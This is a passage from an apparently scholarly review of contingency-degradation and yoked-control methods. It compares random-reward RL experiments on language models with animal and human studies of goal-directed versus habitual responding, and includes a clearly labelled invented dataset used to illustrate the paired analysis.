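Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found evidence against this explanation. With nearly the same settings, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could decline. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only absolute sizes. The unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so a much smaller correction could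 outweigh it over many updates if it always went in the same direction.

A behaviour can become more common even when its contingency with reward is zero. If a degradation test uses an action that the language model already performs often, clipping might maintain that action, and an experimenter could mistake this for insensitivity to contingency. Running the test with and without clipping would help to show whether clipping is responsible.

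### Contamination

A model that saw the test questions before training began might need little further training to recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, report a sign of such contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and incorrect rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

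Results on newer questions support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, a hard US maths competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. Shao and colleagues found that the gains from random and other uninformative rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was released after the model. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so small differences are weak evidence, and the newer questions might be harder for other reasons.

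Contamination can't explain every gain, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and used saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. A version from early in mid-training, the final stage, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Most of that average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%.

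The effect was unstable across 12 versions from mid-training. The average change ranged from an 11.8-point loss to the 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points for only three versions. Comparing only the best run in each group would have made random rewards look much more dependable.

### Model strength and prompts

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit more because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards go to fewer wrong ones. In their experiments, a strong Llama model trained on another model's reasoning improved with random rewards, while a weaker Qwen maths model did not. The Qwen result suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain. The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination as the cause, because Chen and colleagues describe that model's base and teacher as contaminated too.

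Their argument is based on how much credit right answers are expected to lose when random rewards replace accurate ones. If *n* of 16 answers are right, this loss is *n*(16 − *n*)/16, which is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when either two or 14 are right. Because a weak model and a strong one can have the same loss, they consider separately the part that comes from rewarding wrong answers, and show that it shrinks as a model with mostly right answers gets stronger. This helps to explain why random rewards do less damage to strong models, but not why random rewards would improve them.

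Mao and colleagues tested the idea by giving two versions of OLMo 2 identical answers and identical random rewards. One version came from the end of the main stage of its original training and the other from early in mid-training. When the earlier version wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. In each comparison, both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference, and the later model must have responded differently to the same updates.

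The training prompts also matter. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and one run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that random rewards could improve performance when the model trained on a narrow set of maths prompts, but that training on a broad set made its output more random and degraded its abilities.

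Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt with worked examples. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. Training with random rewards brought it to 70.8%, only two points higher.

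In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi considered the question unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping or chance could strengthen an existing behaviour, and the result would depend on whether that behaviour was useful reasoning, recalled answers or something harmful.

### Why a coin toss is not a yoke

A yoked control must receive the same rewards at the same times as its contingent partner. In a coin-toss run, half of all answers receive a reward throughout training. In a correct-reward run, the reward rate equals the model's accuracy on the training questions, so it might start at 0.3 and rise to 0.8. Setting the coin's reward probability to the correct-reward run's average reward rate would match the total reward but not its timing.

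Random rewards also change which questions produce updates. In GRPO, a group of answers to a question produces an update only if it contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of such a mixed group as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ − *p*ᴺ, where *p* is the chance that an answer earns a reward and *N* is the number of answers. With 16 answers and rewards for correctness, this is about 0.56 for a question the model gets right 95% of the time and 0.28 for one it gets right 2% of the time. If coin tosses decide the rewards, it is more than 0.999 for every question.

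A coin-toss run therefore makes an update on nearly every question, including those on which a correct-reward run would make none. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds that the training signal from right-or-wrong rewards is strongest when about half the answers succeed, which is the average rate a fair coin produces. The advantages also differ in size. If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about 3.9, but if a coin rewards eight of the 16, those eight each have an advantage of 1 and the rest have −1.

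The reward rate may not matter much for the final score. Shao and colleagues tried reward probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7 and found gains of 15 to 20 points at all of them, even though at 0.001 only about one of the 64 questions in each training step had any rewarded answer. But the gains came at different speeds. A degradation test usually measures how quickly behaviour changes, so a difference in speed is enough to invalidate the comparison.

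### Shuffling the actual rewards

Shuffling the rewards that the checker gave produces a closer match. Suppose a batch contains two questions with four answers each. The first and third answers to question 1 are right, and all four answers to question 2 are wrong. The rows below show one possible result of each method.

| How rewards are assigned | Question 1 | Question 2 | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
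| By the checker | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Original rewards |
| Shuffled within each question | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Rewards per question and per batch |
| Shuffled across the batch | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Rewards per batch |
| By coin toss | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Neither |

Shuffling within question 1 always produces two advantages of 1 and two of −1, as the correct rewards do, so only their assignment changes. Two rewards can fall on four answers in six equally likely ways. One puts both on the right answers, one puts both on the wrong answers, and four put one on a right answer and one on a wrong answer. Right and wrong answers therefore have the same 0.5 chance of reward, and ΔP within the question is zero. One shuffle in six leaves the rewards where they were, but this is rarer in larger groups. With eight right answers out of 16, it happens on average once in 12,870 shuffles.

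Shuffling rewards across the batch can also change which questions produce an update. Each question has one reward after the shuffle with probability 57%. In that case, the rewarded answer to each question gets an advantage of 1.7, and question 2 produces an update that it would not have produced under correct rewards.

Shuffling rewards within questions also has a weakness, because question 1 still gets all the rewards. Over the whole batch, a right answer has a 0.5 chance of reward and a wrong answer about 0.17, so the pooled ΔP is 0.33. This doesn't affect the basic GRPO update, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, but it would affect an algorithm that compares answers across the batch. Shuffling across the batch is safer for such an algorithm because it brings the pooled ΔP to zero. *ReplayLens* (2026) used a related control outside reward training,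 shuffling labels within each of 192 blocks so that every block kept the same set of labels.

If a run shuffles its own checked rewards, its reward rate still depends on its accuracy, so its total reward falls when its answers get worse. To match a contingent partner throughout training, both copies should work through the same questions in the same order, and the yoked copy should receive the rewards its partner earned on each question. These rewards don't need to be shuffled if the yoked copy samples its own answers with a different random seed, as in Schulz's first experiment. Shuffling is necessary if both copies train on the partner's answers, because replaying the rewards directly would leave the contingency intact.

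Schulz proposes randomly reassigning rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a full-scale training run, and predicts that later learning will slow as the share grows. If rewards were shuffled only among answers to the same question, this would be a language-model version of Lattal's pigeon experiment, in which the share of food that depended on pecking changed while the amount of food stayed nearly constant.

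Work on faulty checkers gives some idea of what to expect. Gupta and Joshi measure these errors with *J*, the chance of reward for a right answer minus the chance for a wrong one, which is the same as ΔP. In one study they survey, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers *J* from 1 to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but it learned nothing when the rewards were reversed on half the questions, which makes *J* zero. Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when they were reversed on 30%, where *J* was still 0.4.

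Reversing rewards also changes how many the model receives. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and rewards are reversed on 40% of questions, it would be rewarded for 56% of its answers instead of 80%, so these studies vary reward rate and contingency together. Shuffling rewards among the answers to each question would vary only the contingency. To turn this into a degradation test, the experimenter would first train a model with correct rewards and then copy it, so that the yoked copy had already learned the contingency that yoking removes.

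## What a fall in responding, or its absence, shows

A yoked agent may press less than its partner for several reasons, and may keep pressing for several others. An experimenter should write down what each explanation predicts before running the test, as Gregory and colleagues did for their punishment experiment with mice.

The table below covers the five arms of the protocol described earlier. A fall means that an agent presses less often than it did before the test. If a row doesn't list an arm, pressing does not fall in that arm.

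| Arms in which pressing falls | Explanation this supports | Explanations it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsignalled, signalled, different outcome, extinction | Pressing depended on the total reward it produced | The agent compares the payoffs of its actions but has no knowledge of cause and effect |
| Unsignalled, different outcome, extinction | Unpredicted reward reduced pressing, through the context or the value of waiting | The signal itself prompts pressing |
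| Unsignalled, signalled, extinction | Pressing depended on the particular outcome it produced | The agent simply prefers coins to gems |
| Unsignalled, signalled, different outcome | Free reward interfered with pressing | Rewards strengthened other behaviour, or the agent spent its time waiting for them |
| Extinction only | Continued reward was enough to maintain pressing | Habit, chance pairings, or failure to detect the change |
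| None | Pressing did not depend on reward during the test | Habit, a valued action, no cost to pressing, or too short a test |
| All five | Something common to every arm reduced pressing | An effect of contingency hidden beneath the general decline |

A simple agent trained on a single sum of rewards should produce the first pattern. The rat experiments fit a mixture of the second and third, because a signal and a different food each helped maintain lever pressing. Falls usually vary in size, so the experimenter should compare them across arms instead of checking whether each one passes a threshold.

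### When pressing falls

According to the time-allocation objection, free reward may reduce pressing by rewarding the agent for doing something else. Hammond's schedule delivered free water only in seconds without a press. A rat that divided its time according to how much water it got from each activity would press less, even if it had learned nothing about whether pressing causes water.

In *Time Allocation of Responding or Not-Responding in a Contingency Degradation Procedure*, Alcalá, Márquez and colleagues (2023) repeated Hammond's experiment with ten thirsty rats in two groups. At first, rats received water only for seconds in which they pressed, with probability 0.12 in one group and 0.20 in the other. The researchers then also gave water for seconds without a press, with probability 0.08 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, which reduced ΔP to 0.04 in both. Pressing fell by a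 larger proportion in the second group. In a later phase, they reduced ΔP to zero in both groups, and pressing fell by the same proportion in each.

Alcalá and colleagues suggest that the rats responded to the ratio of the two probabilities instead of the difference. With ΔP at 0.04, a press was 1.5 times as likely to bring water as a pause in the first group, but only 1.25 times as likely in the second. In the zero-contingency phase, the ratio was 1 for both. But pressing in proportion to ΔP can produce the same pattern, because the first group would keep a third of its earlier rate (0.04/0.12) and the second a fifth (0.04/0.20). Drinking could also have contributed, since each delivery gave five seconds' access to water and the second group received free water more often.

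Alcalá and colleagues also found that the share of time the rats spent pressing closely followed the share of water they obtained by pressing. On logarithmic scales, the slope was 0.95 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.00), with a slight bias towards not pressing. A zero-contingency schedule produces much the same relation whatever the rat does, so this result supports time allocation less strongly than it appears to. If 12% of all seconds bring water, a rat that presses in a quarter of all seconds gets about a quarter of its water in those seconds, and a rat that presses in three quarters gets about three quarters. Alcalá and colleagues call their analysis provisional and say that a firmer test would need a wider range of probabilities.

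Yoking answers part of the objection. The yoked agent's rewards arrive at fixed times, so it never gains a reward by resting that it would have lost by pressing. If it presses on 400 of 1,000 steps, about 16 of its 40 rewards (40%) arrive on those steps, and if it presses on 900, about 90% do. An agent that divides its time between pressing and resting in proportion to the rewards it obtains during each would therefore keep its current rate of pressing, whatever that rate is. Pressing would decline only if something else reduced it, such as a bias towards resting or a penalty for each press.

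The contingent agent gets all its rewards from pressing, so it would keep pressing if it allocated its time by total reward. Time allocation can therefore still explain a difference between the two agents. The signalled and different-outcome arms provide a further check. Resting brings as much reward in those arms as in the unsignalled arm, so an agent that allocates its time by total reward should press equally little in all three.

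Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the agent presses because pressing pays, it holds for an agent that compares the payoffs of pressing and resting. Alcalá and colleagues similarly suggest that time allocation may be how animals respond to the causal structure of their surroundings without learning about causes. The stronger claim that the agent expects a press to bring a coin requires a devaluation test. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent. The experimenter can set its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent then acts without feedback, so it can't learn from the test. An agent that has stored only how well pressing used to pay should keep pressing, while one that expects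 a press to bring a now-worthless coin should stop.

Comparing free reward with extinction tests whether rewarding other activities speeds up the fall in responding. In a 1973 experiment by R. A. Boakes, pigeons' pecking fell faster in extinction than under free food. Both procedures stop food from depending on pecking, but only free food can reward the bird for doing something else. If such reward were the main cause of the fall, pecking should have fallen faster under free food. The comparison isn't decisive, because free food can also follow a peck by chance and keep pecking going.

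The rate of free food also matters. Boakes and Halliday, in *Disinhibition and spontaneous recovery of response decrements produced by free reinforcement*, found that when free food came at a high rate, rats' pressing fell almost as fast as in extinction. However, pressing consistently recovered spontaneously after extinction but showed little sign of recovering under free food. A second test after a break can therefore distinguish the two kinds of fall, even if they looked alike at first.

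People can show the opposite order from Boakes's pigeons. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, healthy volunteers pressed a key in 62% of one-second periods when 60% of presses earned money and pauses earned nothing. They pressed in 38% of periods when there was no money, and in 29% when money came 60% of the time whatever they did. Each condition lasted two minutes and pressing was free, so someone who was earning nothing had good reason to keep trying.

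For the simple policy-gradient agent described earlier, the average update away from pressing is the same in extinction as under free reward. If an artificial agent's pressing falls much faster in one condition than in the other, the experimenter should look for a cause in the algorithm, such as its optimiser.

### When pressing persists

The explanations for continued pressing include habit, a value that the agent places on pressing itself, failure to detect the change, the lack of any cost, chance pairings of presses with rewards, and too short a test. An extra measurement can separate those that are easy to confuse:

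| Explanations to separate | Added measurement | What each predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habit or failure to detect the change | A rating of control from a person, or an agent's value estimates for pressing and resting | Habit: the agent has registered the change but still presses. Failure to detect: its estimate for pressing is still higher |
| Habit or a valued action | A new action that the agent must perform to reach the disconnected lever | Habit: it doesn't perform the new action. Valued action: it does |
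| No cost or habit | A small penalty for each press | No cost: pressing falls. Habit: it falls slowly or not at all |
| No cost or a valued action | A penalty that rises in steps | No cost: pressing falls at the smallest penalty. Valued action: it falls only when the penalty outweighs the value |
| Chance pairings or habit | The same rewards replayed to copies with new random seeds | Chance pairings: copies with more rewards just after a press keep pressing more. Habit: all persist |
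| Failure to detect the change or too short a test | A longer test, followed by some forced rests | Short test: pressing falls with time alone. Failure to detect: it falls only after the forced rests |

The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder shows why the first of these measurements is useful. All 27 healthy volunteers, and all 22 patients whose answers were available, recognised that pressing had made no difference in the zero-contingency blocks. Seventeen volunteers said they had mostly not pressed, and one said they had kept pressing. Three patients said they had mostly not pressed, and ten said they had kept pressing.

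Failure to detect the change therefore can't explain the patients' persistence. The researchers attribute it to habit and weak goal-directed control, but only two patients described it as a habit. Three said they were checking whether anything had changed, and three said they pressed in case the money stopped. Another said that pressing was entertaining and cost nothing. People don't always know why they act, but these answers are a reason to repeat the test with a small cost for pressing.

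Reward rates should also be matched when comparing people's ratings of control. On a scale from −100 to 100, the volunteers' average rating when pressing had no effect rose from −15 with no reward to 0 and then 10 as free money became more frequent. A yoked person receives money as often as one whose presses earn it, so this bias should affect their ratings similarly.

An agent can also be sensitive to a contingency and still act against its own interests. Pigeons will peck a key that signals food even when pecking cancels the food. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared two kinds of trial in the same birds. A peck at a red key cancelled the food, while food after a white key did not depend on pecking and came as often as the bird had obtained it on red-key trials. The birds kept pecking the red key but were sensitive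 to the difference. Without the yoked white-key trials, an experimenter might have mistaken this persistence for complete insensitivity.

Persistence in two tests makes habit more likely, but only if each test could have detected goal-directed behaviour. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever five times for a food pellet or a small drink of sugar water. The lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial and withdrew after the five presses. They expected the lever's arrival to become a strong cue for habitual pressing.

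After training, 11 rats rewarded with pellets and 12 rewarded with sugar water had three degradation sessions, each with ten ordinary trials and a free reward in every gap between trials. Neither group pressed more slowly in a reward-free test the next day. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to their reward by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. These rats ate or drank much less of it, but pressed as much as rats without the aversion.

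Both results suggest habit, but the degradation test was weak. The free rewards came when the lever was out of the chamber. While the lever was available, pressing it five times was still the only way to earn a reward, so a rat had no reason to stop. Vandaele and colleagues accept that they may not have degraded the contingency enough. In another test, the pellet rats pressed less after eating their fill of pellets. Vandaele and colleagues suspect general fullness caused this, because the pellets supplied more calories than the sugar water used for comparison.

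Rats in a separate experiment could press for sugar water at any time, and they remained sensitive to devaluation after as many as 43 sessions. Vandaele and colleagues didn't give these rats the degradation test. If the test had reduced their pressing, the lack of an effect in the other rats would be much better evidence of habit. An experimenter with artificial agents should run the test on an agent already known to adjust to changes in reward. Delivering free rewards between an agent's episodes would repeat the problem with the rats, because it would leave ΔP within each episode unchanged.

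The experimenter needs the press rate throughout the test to tell a slow decline from no decline. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* plotted only the final rate. An agent that pressed on 80% of trials at the end might have settled at that rate or might still have been slowing down.

### Choosing what to measure

Anything that makes an agent less active will lower its response rate. A choice between two actions is less affected, because tiredness or a general loss of interest should reduce both. In *Social Isolation in Adolescence Disrupts Cortical Development and Goal-Dependent Decision-Making in Adulthood*, mice could respond at both openings for ten minutes, but received no pellets, on the day after the degraded and non-degraded sessions. *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control* used a similar 15-minute test a day after the last of seven sessions.

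A choice measure can miss an effect that spreads to both actions. Suppose an agent presses each of two levers on 40% of steps, and degrading the contingency on one lowers both rates to 20%. The agent still shows no preference, although it presses each lever half as often. Experimenters should therefore record response rates as well as choices.

A test without reward is also an extinction session if the agent's weights can change, so the experimenter should freeze them first. Even with frozen weights, the absence of reward may affect the choices of an agent that has memory and receives reward as an input, so its earliest choices are the most informative.

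An agent may also press less because it has lost interest in the outcome. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* checked this in mice by counting entries into the food magazine, the recess where pellets arrive. Over eight days of free food, lever presses fell significantly (p < 0.001), but magazine entries did not (p = 0.082). The mice also went to the magazine promptly when a pellet arrived, so they evidently still wanted the food.

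Magazine entries are weaker evidence about what the mice expected from a press. Under free food, the mice no longer went to the magazine straight after pressing. But even when half of their presses earned a pellet, they had rarely gone there after an unrewarded press. Their earlier entries were probably reactions to the pellet's arrival, so the lack of entries under free food doesn't show that they had stopped expecting food from a press.

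An artificial agent whose reward arrives automatically has nothing to collect, so the experimenter has to add an equivalent check. For example, each coin could appear beside the agent and pay out only when the agent picks it up. If the yoked agent presses less but collects coins as promptly as before, it still seeks the outcome. Missed or late coins would break the match in reward, so the experimenter should compare which coins each agent collects and when, as well as which coins appear.

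### Analysing matched pairs

Copies of one agent count as a single observation, so the experimenter should calculate one difference for each pair. Schulz did this with the twin language models. When three pairs came from each of eight starting models, Schulz averaged the three differences for each model and analysed eight numbers instead of 24.

Schulz used an exact sign-flip test. If control over reward made no difference, each pair's result would be equally likely to favour either copy. Eight pairs have 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations of signs. If all eight differences point the same way, only two combinations are as extreme, the observed one and its reverse, so p = 2/256, or 0.0078. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so the result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold even if all five differences pointed the same way.

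The following data are invented. An experimenter trains eight agents from different starting weights until each presses on 90% of steps. A contingent copy, an unsignalled yoked copy and a signalled yoked copy of each agent then run for 100,000 steps. The last four columns give the percentage of the final 10,000 steps on which each copy pressed, and the difference between the contingent and unsignalled yoked copies.

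| Agent | Rewards to each copy | Unsignalled copy's ΔP, first 5,000 steps | Contingent | Unsignalled | Signalled | Contingent minus unsignalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,640 | 0.01 | 97 | 31 | 35 | 66 |
| 2 | 9,480 | −0.01 | 95 | 42 | 36 | 53 |
| 3 | 9,730 | −0.02 | 98 | 25 | 34 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,560 | 0.03 | 96 | 88 | 85 | 8 |
| 5 | 9,790 | 0.00 | 99 | 37 | 44 | 62 |
| 6 | 9,370 | 0.01 | 94 | 45 | 37 | 49 |
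| 7 | 9,650 | −0.01 | 97 | 29 | 31 | 68 |
| 8 | 9,540 | 0.00 | 96 | 39 | 42 | 57 |
| Average | 9,595 | 0.00 | 96.5 | 42 | 43 | 54.5 |

On average, the contingent copies pressed on 54.5 percentage points more of their steps than their unsignalled partners did. The eight differences have a standard deviation of 20.4, so the standard error is 20.4/√8, or 7.2. With eight pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 37 to 72 points. All eight differences are positive, so the sign-flip test gives p = 0.0078. Treating the 160,000 final steps of these two groups as separate observations would make the interval far too narrow, because steps from the same copy are not independent.

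Agent 4's result is not visible in the average: its unsignalled copy hardly slowed down. That copy's obtained ΔP early in the test was 0.03, so chance pairings might have encouraged it to press. But the agent's signalled copy, which used a different random seed, also kept pressing. This suggests the cause lies in agent 4 itself, so the experimenter should check how often its copies rested and whether their value estimates changed. The published result should still include this agent.

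Readers can make this kind of check if the experimenter reports the obtained ΔP for each agent. The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder reported the programmed contingencies beside the average experienced ones, and the two were almost perfectly correlated. Averages can agree even when a few individuals experienced something different. The experimenter should also publish the reward times and how many of the yoked copies' rewards came on or just after a press.

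To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A non-significant difference is not enough. In the invented data, the signalled copies pressed on 1 percentage point more steps than the unsignalled ones, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 6. With a margin of 10 points, this would support the claim that the signal made no important difference, but with a margin of 5 it would not, because the interval extends to 6. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many agents.

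An interval can also bound the possible harm. In Schulz's comparison of yoked copies with copies that received no reward, the interval includes a small net loss in later learning, of at most 0.22 points.
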